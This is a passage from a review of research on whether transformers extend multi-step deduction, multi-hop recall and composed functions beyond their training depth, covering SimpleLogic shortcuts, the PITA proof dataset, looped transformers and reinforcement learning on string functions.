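| Labels-first | Labels-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Labels-first, with more alternative proofs | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

A model that had learned to deduce would do well on all of these tests, because they all use the same logic. Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT relied on statistical features of the training problems.

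The number of rules is one such feature. Suppose the only fact is that Alice is kind, and the query is whether Alice is brave. Two random rules probably don't contain a chain from "kind" to "brave", but 80 probably do, and adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A model could get most of the 80-rule problems right from the number of rules alone.

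To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict answers, the researchers selected problems so that half the answers were "true" at each number of rules up to 80. On these balanced problems, the original rules-first model's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% at six steps on the labels-first test, instead of 57.3%. Counting rules therefore explains only part of the failure.

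Removing every such feature would require generating many more problems, because a combination of features can predict the answer better than a single feature. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". Among those that also had 58 rules and a particular average rule length, the share was 99.1%. Balancing that one combination would take at least 56 times as many generated problems.

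All of these tests used depths the models had trained on, so they don't measure depth extrapolation. But they show that accuracy near 100% across a range of depths is weak evidence that a model has learned a procedure it could extend.

The objection applies only partly to the RoBERTa experiment. Clark and colleagues asked several questions about each text, half with the answer "true" and half with "false", so the model could not infer the answer from the number of rules alone. It could still have used a feature involving the question, such as how often the queried property appears in the rules. For provable statements, they also tested the effect of deleting one sentence from the text. If the proof depended on that sentence, the model changed its verdict to "false" 81% of the time. If it did not, the model kept its verdict over 99% of the time. A model relying on crude statistics is unlikely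 to separate the two cases this well, but one that deduced reliably would have changed its verdict every time the deletion broke the proof.

### Required steps and fewer shortcuts

A problem labelled "five steps" may have a shorter proof than the one it was built from. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, checked for this by counting the steps that occur in every possible proof. The five-step questions in ProofWriter, the successor to the dataset of Clark and colleagues, had 4.74 such steps on average. In FLD×2, another deduction dataset, problems labelled five steps had only about two. The depth of ProofWriter questions is therefore real, but the five-step questions are not very varied, requiring only 42 combinations of rule types. If the original dataset is similar, going from three steps to five mostly meant repeating familiar kinds of step, which was also one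 of Davis's criticisms of the iGSM arithmetic problems.

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) used a version of SimpleLogic with fewer shortcuts in the data. They paired problems with near-copies that have similar statistics but the opposite answer, which reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They trained eight-layer models from scratch on problems of up to six steps and tested them on problems of up to twelve.

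When the models also learned to write out steps, the paired problems raised the accuracy of direct answers at seven to twelve steps by about nine percentage points. In models with enough layers, direct answers were nearly as accurate as written steps on larger or differently structured problems, but not on deeper ones. Vompa and Tammet conclude that depth extrapolation still requires written steps. RoBERTa extrapolated without them, but it was a larger, pretrained model and only had to extend from three steps to five.

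Deeper deduction problems also tend to have longer texts. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on problems in the logic programming language Prolog. In an initial statistical analysis, text length accounted for most of the failures, and proof depth showed no significant effect. When the researchers then asked questions of zero to ten steps about the same set of texts, depth and length each lowered accuracy, by comparable amounts.

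### The PITA dataset

If writing out steps lets models reason to greater depths, models that write proofs should extrapolate better than models that answer directly. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) tested this with PITA, a dataset of more than 23 million logical statements and their proofs. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

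Each statement combines variables such as *p* and *q* with "and", "or" and "implies". It counts as true only if it holds for every combination of true and false variables. For example, "*p* implies (*q* or *p*)" counts as true, but "*p* or *q*" counts as false because it fails when both variables are false.

The proofs record a search, including its failed attempts. For "*p* implies (*q* or *p*)", the search assumes *p* and then has to establish "*q* or *p*". It tries to prove *q*, fails, backtracks, and then proves *p*. For a false statement, the search tries every option before it returns "false".

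Tong and colleagues define depth as the number of distinct proof states in this record, where a state consists of the current assumptions and what remains to be shown. This count includes dead ends, so it measures the amount of search rather than the longest chain of dependent steps, and it can be much larger than the composition depth. They define breadth as the number of different statements of a given size, ignoring variable names and the order and grouping of items joined by "and" or "or".

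PITA has four parts, which the paper calls splits. The last column divides each split's total tokens by its number of statements:

| Split | Statements | Number | Tokens per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Any statement with up to five symbols, not counting connectives | 3.6 million | about 390 |
| IMPLY | Only "implies", with up to seven symbols | 11 million | about 1,050 |
| OR | "*p* implies (*q*₁ or *q*₂ or …)", true if *p* is in the list | 8.7 million | about 9,000 |
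| PHP | Variants of the pigeonhole principle | 51,000 | about 19,600 |

By the pigeonhole principle (PHP), if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. The PHP statements limit which holes each pigeon can use, and the task is to determine whether certain pairs must share one. A proof may have to cover very many arrangements. FULL and IMPLY are broad and shallow, while OR and PHP are narrow and deep.

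The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on each split. They trained some to write the proof and then the verdict, and others to give only the verdict. The training data included proofs of every length up to the split's median, and the tests used statements with longer proofs. Both kinds of model were accurate on new statements with proof lengths in the training range.

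### Where written proofs helped and where they hurt

Beyond that range, writing the proof helped on the two broad splits and hurt on the two narrow ones. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter model on PHP and the 32-billion-parameter model on the others. The "no verdict" column gives the share of written proofs that never reached a verdict.

| Split | Direct answer | Written proof | No verdict | Chance level |
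|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% | 55% |
| IMPLY | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% | 15% |
| OR | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 47% |
| PHP | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% | 58% |

Tong and colleagues reported that direct answers had an advantage of up to 50 percentage points on PHP. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern across the four splits.

About half of the PHP proofs never ended. The software stopped each output at 32,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if it had no verdict. In one example, the model reproduced the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59 and never finished, although the correct proof was well within the limit. PHP proofs are so long on average that some correct ones may have exceeded the limit.

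Unfinished proofs explain only part of the gap. Outputs that reached a verdict were right about 72% of the time (36.6 out of 50.6), still below the direct models' 83.4%. Small mistakes that accumulate over a long proof could explain some of these errors.

Tong and colleagues define chance as the accuracy of guessing "true" and "false" in the proportions found in training, which differ from those in the test. False statements tend to have longer proofs, probably because the search has to try every option. In IMPLY, 99% of the training statements were true, but only 14.3% of the test statements were. Guessing "true" 99% of the time would therefore give an accuracy of about 15% on the test.

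The direct models beat this low bar on IMPLY, but always answering "false" would have scored 85.7% there, more than either kind of model, and 86.8% on PHP. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true statements and on false ones, removes this advantage. On IMPLY, it reduces the lead of written proofs from about 42 percentage points to between 8 and 11. On PHP, the direct models reach a balanced accuracy of 90.5%, so they were not just answering "false", while the models with written proofs reach at most 59.4%. The models with written proofs therefore still do better on IMPLY and worse on PHP, but raw accuracy greatly exaggerates the benefit of proofs on IMPLY.

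These scores measure only whether the verdict is right, whereas Ye and colleagues required every step of an arithmetic solution to be right. Tong and colleagues also used Lean to check 100 outputs per split from 7-billion-parameter models. On FULL, every step was valid in 84% of the outputs with correct verdicts. On IMPLY, the figure was only 39%, and the model had validly proved just one of the 37 statements it called true. On PHP, it validly proved none of the 15 it called true. Much of the apparent extrapolation on IMPLY therefore consisted of correct verdicts without valid proofs.

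To test whether training on proofs helps even when the model doesn't write one during the test, the researchers took models already trained on proofs and continued training one copy on verdicts alone and another on proofs. On FULL, median accuracy was 69% for the copies that answered directly and 82% for those that wrote proofs. On IMPLY, it was 30% and 57%. On these splits, writing the proof during the test helped beyond the effect of seeing proofs in training.

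### How direct answers could avoid the depth

The success of direct answers on OR and PHP may not show depth extrapolation in a single pass, because both splits can be answered without the long computation. An OR proof works through nested brackets one alternative at a time, but a direct answer only requires checking whether the first variable appears again, which attention can do without following the brackets. Each extra alternative lengthens the proof but adds little or no composition depth to the direct check.

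The PHP statements come from only 36 sets of conditions on pigeons and holes, bracketed in every possible way. The bracketing changes the order of the search, and so may change the length of the proof, but it doesn't affect whether the statement is true. The same conditions could therefore appear with a short proof in training and a long one in the test. A direct model could succeed by recognising the conditions and recalling the verdict, while a model that writes the proof has to carry out the longer search. Testing on conditions absent from training would show how much the direct models relied on recall.

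The four splits also confound the effects of breadth and depth, since the broad ones are shallow and the narrow ones are deep. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the splits differ in syntax, vocabulary, length and search behaviour too. A split that was both broad and deep would help to separate the effect of breadth from that of depth.

### A small model of the reversal

To see whether the reversal could occur outside PITA, the researchers studied a much simpler task called transitive inference. It has *B* separate chains (the breadth) of *D* symbols each (the depth), and each symbol leads to the next in its chain. Given two symbols, the model has to decide whether the first leads to the second, directly or through other symbols. Related symbols are at most a fixed distance apart in training and farther apart in the test.

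The model is a one-layer transformer with no position encoding. One version answers directly. The other first lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain, so the first symbol appears twice if it belongs to that chain.

As breadth increased, the direct version's accuracy on longer distances fell roughly in proportion to 1/*B*², while the version with the list stayed accurate. Tong and colleagues explain that each added chain creates more unrelated pairs in training, which push the model towards answering "unrelated" for distances it has not seen. The list removes the difference between near and distant pairs because, without position encoding, the order of the symbols hardly matters, and a distant pair followed by its whole chain contains the same symbols as a near pair followed by that chain.

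Greater depth is harder for the version with the list. Its attention spreads almost evenly over all *L* symbols in the text, so the model works with their average. If the symbols are random vectors, each coordinate of the average has variance 1/*L* when no symbol repeats and (*L* + 2)/*L*² when one appears twice. The second variance is larger by only a fraction 2/*L*, which is 20% for ten symbols and 2% for a hundred. With vectors of *H* numbers, accuracy can exceed 50% by at most an amount proportional to √*H*/*L*. Doubling the depth therefore requires a model four times as wide, compared with twice as wide for direct answers.

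This model gives a plausible reason why written steps help on broad tasks. It is less informative about the failures on PHP, for three reasons:

- The list has the same length for near and distant pairs, so the model never has to write more than it did in training.
- The analysis assumes that the list is complete and correct, which rules out unfinished proofs, the most common failure on PHP.
- The limit on depth concerns how well a model can learn its training data, but the PITA models learned theirs and failed on longer proofs.

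Tong and colleagues accept that the two tasks may involve different mechanisms, but they present the small model as evidence that the reversal is not limited to proof search.

### Every length up to the median

The PITA models trained on proofs of many lengths, just as the iGSM arithmetic models trained on problems with varying numbers of operations, but this did not ensure that they could finish longer proofs. About half of the PHP models' longer proofs still ran to the token limit.

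Other differences from iGSM may explain why. An iGSM solution contains only the steps that the answer needs, while a PITA proof includes dead ends and returns to earlier states, so the model must track which options it has already tried. PITA proofs in the deep splits are also many times longer than iGSM solutions. Ye and colleagues trained on tens of billions of tokens of new problems, while Tong and colleagues fine-tuned on about 80,000 examples per split and found that accuracy had usually stopped improving by then, so more of the same training would probably not have been enough.

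Training data that covers a range of lengths can also have gaps in other respects. The IMPLY models were trained on many proof lengths but very few false statements, and false statements made up most of the test. The SimpleLogic models were trained on every depth from zero to six but failed at those same depths on problems from a different generator.

Variety across problems doesn't guarantee extrapolation to longer ones either. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026), a study of route planning, found that models transferred well to maps they had never seen but consistently failed on longer routes.

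## Multi-hop questions answered without written steps

Deduction problems put every fact and rule in the prompt, but a multi-hop question can depend on facts the model learned in training and has to recall from its weights. Suppose the training text states that Jennifer's advisor is Robert, Robert's teacher is Flora, and Flora's instructor is Emil. Answering "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of Jennifer?" takes three lookups, or hops: from Jennifer to Robert, from Robert to Flora, and from Flora to Emil. Neither Robert nor Flora appears in the question, so a model that writes no intermediate steps has to find both within one forward pass. A question with *k* hops has composition depth *k*.

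### Training data needed for each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on such questions. Their larger dataset has 20 relations and 500 people in five groups of 100. Every relation leads from one group to the next, so each question starts with one of the 100 people in the bottom group. The training text contained every fact and a random selection of questions with their answers. The test used other questions with the same number of hops.

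| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Accuracy with that many | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100% | 6.3% |

Learning to answer four-hop questions took 100 times as many training questions as learning to answer two-hop questions. Yao and colleagues call this growth exponential, although they base that on only three depths. But the share of possible questions needed for training fell from a half to an eighth.

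The researchers attribute the growth to the number of possible relation sequences, not the number of facts in each chain. When the first two relations were the same in every four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough. But a fixed pair of relations always leads from Jennifer to the same person, so the model could have learned the pair as a single lookup. The questions would then require fewer steps as well as being less varied, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

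A curriculum that introduced easier questions first greatly reduced the number of four-hop questions the model needed. The model trained on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions together, and finally on those plus four-hop questions. This way, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, five times the base number, plus 132,000 shallower ones. Mixing in the same shallower questions from the start helped little, and the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions. With the curriculum, the part of the network that performs the first lookup formed early, and later stages added to it.

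Yao and colleagues tested each model only at a depth it had trained on, so these results don't measure extrapolation.

### One lookup after another, up the layers

Yao and colleagues then examined how the successful four-hop model found its answers. Probes could identify every person along the chain from the model's internal vector at the last token before the answer. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced that vector, one layer at a time, with the vector from another question whose chain differed in only one person. If the probability of the right answer dropped, the model was using information about that person at that layer.

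Changing the first person found had the strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in deeper layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in still deeper layers. The model was therefore following the chain one hop at a time through its layers. The probing of the iGSM arithmetic models included no such causal test.

If each hop takes some layers, deeper questions should need more of them. Yao and colleagues prove a version of this. For a transformer with *L* layers, *H* attention heads per layer and internal vectors of *d* numbers stored at *p* bits each, there are sets of relations for which *k* hops require

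*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*).

The proof counts how much information can reach the end of the question. The relations come before the starting person in the text, so the last four tokens can learn about them only through attention. Every head in every layer delivers one vector to each of these tokens, for at most 4*LpdH* bits in total. The researchers then construct two relations whose chains of length *k* produce at least (3/2)ᵏ different overall functions. Telling these functions apart takes more than *k*/2 bits, and rearranging gives the bound.

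The argument assumes that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the starting person. Otherwise the heads could pick out different information for each person, and the count would no longer hold. Yao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable but leave open whether the theorem holds without it.

The bound is also very loose. For their model, with 768 numbers per vector and 12 heads, and assuming 16 bits per number, it requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. It shows that the number of layers must eventually grow in proportion to *k*, but it doesn't explain why a small model fails at three or four hops. A direct test on their smaller dataset is more useful for that. Two-layer models scored 31% on two-hop questions. Four-layer models scored 97% on two hops, 100% on three and 83% on four, and adding a fifth layer raised the four-hop score to 95%.

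### Why a later hop can't use a fact stored too early

The model needs enough layers, and the facts also have to be stored in the right ones, because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own parameters. Suppose training has stored "Robert's teacher is Flora" in layers 2 to 4. The model can use the fact there to answer a question about Robert's teacher. But if the question is about the teacher of Jennifer's advisor, the model may not identify Robert as the advisor until layer 5. It can't go back to layer 2 within the same pass to look up his teacher, so it would need a second copy of the fact in a higher layer.

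Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that training on single-fact questions does little to make a model store that second copy. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts and on two-hop questions that used only 38,000 of them. It learned the other 2,000 only as single facts. After long training, it could use these facts as the first hop of a question but never as the second.

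The difference comes from how the model answered single-fact questions. The lower layers found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only converted it into an output. The upper layers therefore learned to look up the 38,000 facts that served as second hops in training, but not the other 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the model ran the same four layers twice. The second hop could then use any fact that the first hop could. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was one of the 2,000, and to 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the same change gave 79% and 66%. These questions combined facts in new ways but used a number of hops seen in training. The reason for the improvement also applies to greater depths, because a third or tenth hop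 can use the same stored facts if the model runs the same layers again.

### Looped transformers trained hop by hop

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with looped transformers that repeat a block of four GPT-2-style layers and answer only after the last loop. Six loops give 24 layers of computation with the parameters of four.

The first experiment repeated the two-hop test with facts that training never combined. Looped models learned to combine them. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two loops, never did, however long it trained. The looped models needed around 10,000 passes through the data to learn this, compared with about 100 to memorise the training questions, so they would have appeared to fail if training had stopped earlier.

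For greater depths, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations, with 15,000 questions at each depth. They trained each model in stages:

1. The model trains on single facts and two-hop questions.
2. When it answers 95% of held-out two-hop questions correctly, three-hop questions join the training data.
3. Each further depth joins in the same way, and all the earlier questions stay in.
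4. Training ends when the model can't reach 95% at the newest depth.

The training data therefore cover every depth up to a limit, as in the iGSM experiments, but the limit depends on the model.

In this dataset, no two entities have the same answer for the same relation. An earlier version lacked this rule, and models trained on up to 40 hops appeared to extrapolate to 80-hop questions. But when entities share an answer, chains with different starting points can merge, so after many hops the last few relations almost determine the result. Swapping internal states on a 60-hop question confirmed that the model relied mostly on those relations.

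Models trained with more loops could learn deeper questions, up to 13 hops with six loops and up to 16 with eight. Varying the number of loops at random between two and eight from one training batch to the next raised the limit to about 20 hops. The model trained this way needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master four hops but then fewer than 8,000 for each further hop, which suggests that it had learned a step it could reuse.

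However, even after learning such a step, all the models struggled beyond their training depth when they ran the same number of loops as in training. They extrapolated only when they ran more loops at test time, and only if they had trained with more than four.

### The test with matched training data

Each model was trained up to its own limit, so models with more loops were also trained on deeper questions. Either the extra loops or the deeper questions could explain better extrapolation. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained another set of models, all on the same data, with questions of up to 12 hops. The table gives the results with extra loops at test time.

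| Training data | Loops in training | Deepest training questions | Deepest questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the model's own limit | 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| Up to the model's own limit | 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |
| Same for all models | 6 | 12 hops | 14 hops |
| Same for all models | 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| Same for all models | 2 to 8, varied | 12 hops | 19 hops |

Training with eight loops instead of six on the same questions increased the extrapolation from two extra hops to seven, so the number of training loops has an effect independent of the questions. Varying the number of loops gave no further advantage here, so its main benefit is making it possible for the model to learn from deeper questions.

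Kohli and colleagues conclude that the largest number of loops in training determines how far a model can extrapolate, but one of their follow-up experiments limits this claim. They trained models with a varying number of loops, up to a maximum of 8, 12 or 16. For each model, they divided the greatest question depth it solved by the greatest depth it had learned in training. This ratio did not consistently rise with the maximum number of loops or the number of layers in the block. Going from six loops to eight helped, but further increases may not.

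In the same follow-up, models that had so far learned only two-hop questions didn't extrapolate at all, even with extra loops. Their ratio rose above one only as the curriculum added deeper questions. Repeating the layers makes extrapolation possible, but a model still has to be trained on several depths before it learns a step it can repeat.

Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers, trained on the same curriculum, learned deeper questions than a four-layer one but did not extrapolate. They didn't learn questions as deep as looped models with the same amount of computation did, even though they had more parameters, so capacity doesn't explain the difference. However, the looped models had extra computation at test time, which ordinary transformers can't use because they can't run extra layers. Looped models failed without extra loops, which suggests that sharing parameters would not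 have been enough by itself.

### Too many loops

Running more loops helps only up to a point. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the score of the correct answer exceeded that of its strongest competitor. This margin grew over the first loops, peaked and then shrank, which they call overthinking. The peak was lower for deeper questions, so extra loops more easily led to wrong answers on them. The model trained with a varying number of loops lost its margin more slowly, but running it for more than 15 loops did not further improve its results on questions deeper than those in training.

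A model therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping as soon as the predictions settled often ended the computation too early, while the model was still uncertain. Also requiring the model to be confident gave better results. With this rule, the model ran more loops on deeper questions without being given their depth.

The results also depend on the parameters' starting values. Kohli and colleagues set some of them to zero so that the block initially passes its input through unchanged. With ordinary random starting values, five runs of the same five-loop model differed greatly, as runs also did in long addition. Some solved deeper questions with more loops, while one did not improve at all.

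### Looping over a graph in the prompt

Chen tested looped transformers on problems where the facts are in the input instead of the weights. In the main task, the model receives a network of points joined by one-way links and must determine whether a path leads from one point to another. Chen restricted attention so that each point receives information only from points directly linked to it. Information can then travel only one link per loop, so a path of eight links takes at least eight loops.

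The models were trained on paths of one to five links, with five to eight loops. Given enough loops, the looped model answered every question correctly on paths of up to eight links, 1.6 times the training depth, but fell to chance at ten. An ordinary transformer with four times as many parameters scored 77% at six links and was at chance from eight onwards, so it extrapolated only one link beyond its training. The looped model's limit depended on its size, since a version twice as wide solved 84% of ten-link questions.

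The ratio of 1.6 matches Kohli and colleagues' result of 19 hops after training on 12, but the tasks differ too much to support a general conclusion. Chen's model doesn't have to recall facts, and the restriction on its attention supplies part of the procedure.

On two tasks without that restriction, looping improved accuracy little or not at all. The first was evaluating nested true-or-false expressions, with training up to depth 8. The looped model stayed above 90% at depth 14. It averaged 95% on the deeper expressions, while an ordinary transformer with about six times as many parameters averaged 97%. The second was working out family relations from shuffled sentences. The looped model scored at least 66% at depths 6 and 7 but was close to chance by depth 9. Ordinary transformers can therefore extrapolate on some tasks, and looping may mainly save parameters on those tasks.

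Chen also found that training a model to answer early can reduce its accuracy. The models normally received feedback only on their answer after the last loop. When Chen added feedback after every loop, accuracy at ten links fell from 84% to about chance. The models trained this way also got 65% to 70% of 12-link questions right after a single loop, when information about the path could not yet have arrived. They must have been guessing from other features, possibly the number of links in the network. Even a small amount of early feedback had this effect.

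### What the loops compute, and how they fail

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside two looped models, each with a three-layer block, trained on chains of up to 11 hops. One follows the design of Kohli and colleagues. The other runs as many loops as the question has tokens and adds the original input again before each loop. The models also differ in several other ways, so comparing them doesn't show which design choice caused a result.

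The model that rereads its input keeps the current entity at one fixed position, a marker at the end of the question. In each loop, attention at that marker moves to the next relation and the model updates the entity. In the other model, the entity reached after each hop appears at the position of that hop's relation, and the chain advances by one or two positions per loop.

To check the account of the first model, Liang and colleagues replaced the entity stored at the marker with one from a different question. The model correctly applied the original question's next relation to the new entity 95.2% of the time at hop 14, three hops beyond its training range. This is direct evidence that the model reuses a learned step at depths it was not trained on.

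The internal states deteriorate on much longer questions. On 29-hop questions, the model that rereads its input got only 5.5% of hops 12 to 19 right. Replacing the state at the marker with the state the same model had reached, at the same loop, on a 19-hop version of the question raised accuracy to 83.6%. The tested hops were the same in both cases, so much of the failure came from the length of the question and not from the number of hops already completed, which an accuracy curve alone would not have shown.

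In the other model, an entity can remain readable but become useless for the next hop. When an entity had just been computed, the correct next entity scored 0.650. After further loops this score fell to 0.038, although the original entity could still be read 96.9% of the time. Adding a direction estimated from other examples to the vector restored the score to 0.698. This decline could partly explain why extra loops do harm, since the model has to use each result soon after computing it. Neither model reliably recovered from mistakes, so one wrong entity usually made the rest of the chain wrong.

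Success also depended on the task. In one set of problems, the models had to repeatedly multiply a number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. Both models extrapolated more often when the modulus was composite, such as 50, than when it was prime. With a modulus of 50, the result of multiplying by 10 depends only on the previous number's remainder after division by 5, so the model doesn't need the exact number. With a prime modulus, the model always needs the exact number unless the multiplier is zero. On some composite moduli, the models answered longer problems correctly even though most of the intermediate values were hard to find inside them. As in the first dataset of Kohli and colleagues, a correct answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model carried out every step.

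### Facts that training implies but never states

A model also fails a multi-hop question if it lacks one of the facts it needs. Training data often imply facts without stating them. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) measured how many of these implied facts a model learns. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 places and actions that lead from one place to another. In one world, going forward and then right always leads to the same place as going right and then forward.

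Suppose the training data show that forward leads from place 1 to place 0, and that right leads from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. Then forward must lead from 3 to 2. This unseen fact takes one round of inference, so it has proof depth 1. If one of the three facts behind it also had to be inferred first, the proof depth would be 2. Proof depth differs from the number of hops in a question, because each test question is about the result of a single action.

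A transformer trained on paths of two actions, without seeing the place in between, recovered 95% of the unseen facts at proof depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. Beyond that, it did no better than chance. Compounding errors would have produced a slower decline. Each inference uses three other facts, so even if each of those facts and the inference itself had only a 95% chance of being correct, accuracy at depth 2 would be about 81%.

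Longer training paths helped, even with the same number of training steps. With four actions per path, accuracy at proof depth 2 rose to 95%, but accuracy on the deepest facts levelled off at roughly 20%. When the training data showed the place after every action, the models recovered nothing at any depth. Detkov and Thomson explain that a model can then predict each step separately and never has to combine actions. This finding concerns what training stores in the weights, so it does not contradict the benefit of written steps when a model answers a question.

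### Two hops after ordinary pretraining

All these models were trained on data full of multi-hop questions or paths, but ordinary text contains far fewer clear examples. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested how much two-hop ability a model acquires from such text by training transformers with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of filtered web text.

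The prompt contains all the facts, so the model doesn't have to recall anything from its weights. Three sentences give people's birth years, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The question asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The smaller transformers stayed within five percentage points of that, and the 8-billion-parameter ones reached about 50%. Most of the larger models' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts.

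When the prompt stated a birth year directly, the same models answered nearly every question about it, so their difficulty was in combining two facts. They are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, had no training after pretraining, and had to answer immediately. Nobody counted the two-hop examples in the web text, so the result doesn't measure extrapolation from a known depth. It is consistent with the large data requirement that Yao and colleagues found. In an earlier synthetic experiment from the same series, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow chains of facts in its prompt almost perfectly, because its training data contained many examples of the task.

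## Reinforcement learning on composed string functions

Nearly all the models discussed so far learned by predicting the next token of text that researchers had prepared. Yuan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's own successful attempts, to teach a model to combine string functions it already knew. The model then solved deeper combinations than any in the RL training.

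### The depths in each training stage

The task has 25 functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate letters, so it turns "tihess" into "tihes". Other functions reverse a string, repeat it or remove its vowels. A problem such as func_15(func_16(x)) has depth 2.

In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They gave it 50,000 single-function problems with the code for each function and collected its correct solutions. They then removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these solutions. The model now had to remember each function, as the multi-hop models had to recall facts, but it could write out its reasoning.

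The second stage was RL, with a reward only for a correct final string. One copy of the model trained on 50,000 single-function problems, another on 50,000 problems that combined two functions, and a third on 25,000 of each. This stage used only some of the functions, and the test problems combined the others, so every test combination was new and the model had not practised those functions since the first stage.

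The copy trained on pairs saw only two depths, depth 1 in the first stage and depth 2 in the second, whereas the iGSM arithmetic models trained on every number of operations up to 15 or 21. The copy trained on pairs also solved deeper problems, so training on many depths is not always necessary. However, Llama had almost certainly been trained on a lot of code with nested function calls, so two depths might not be enough for a model trained from scratch.

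### Accuracy on deeper compositions

Yuan and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts problems and then trains by next-token prediction on only its correct solutions. They ran several rounds of rejection fine-tuning on problems with two functions.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
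| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on combinations. When the RL data included pairs, accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from 1% to about 15%, and the models solved some problems that combined five. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the lack of incentive to combine skills also explains the failures on combined mathematical skills in *OMEGA*.

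Accuracy falls faster with depth than it would from compounding errors alone. A success rate of 64% on two functions corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four. The extra drop may be partly because some functions double, repeat or mirror a string, so functions applied later often have longer strings to process.

To see what RL had changed, the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Before the second stage, the model's most common failure was to ignore the composition, for example by analysing only one function. This remained the most common failure after RL on single functions or rejection fine-tuning on pairs. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the composition, and its most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

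With more attempts at each problem, the starting model caught up on compositions of one or two functions. On five functions, however, the model trained on single functions and pairs extended its lead from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. RL therefore did more than raise the probability of answers that the starting model already gave fairly often, although the starting model might still find some of the trained model's solutions with far more attempts.

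Llama's pretraining data is unknown, so it is unclear how much the model could already do before RL. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, removed that uncertainty by pretraining a transformer only on known chains of symbol-rewriting steps. After RL with a reward for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when the pretrained model was given many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning also helped at first, but its gains then levelled off.

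### Transfer to arithmetic puzzles

Yuan and colleagues next tested whether training on string functions helps a model solve Countdown puzzles, in which the solver must combine given numbers arithmetically, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can be combined to reach 99 as 95 + 18 − 14.

A model fine-tuned on basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Adding RL on single string functions raised this to 20%, and adding RL on both single functions and composed pairs raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on pairs solved about 6%, while the others solved close to 0%. None of these models had RL on Countdown. A model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely, so the transfer depended on knowing the basic skills first.

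The researchers interpret this as a general ability to combine skills. But Countdown also requires trying out expressions and checking them, and RL on pairs may have helped by making the model more persistent or careful. The comparison with RL on single functions rules out a benefit from RL in general, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Starting without two-part examples

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where RL did not teach composition. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. A two-part problem might require finding an unknown number, then using it in a calculation.

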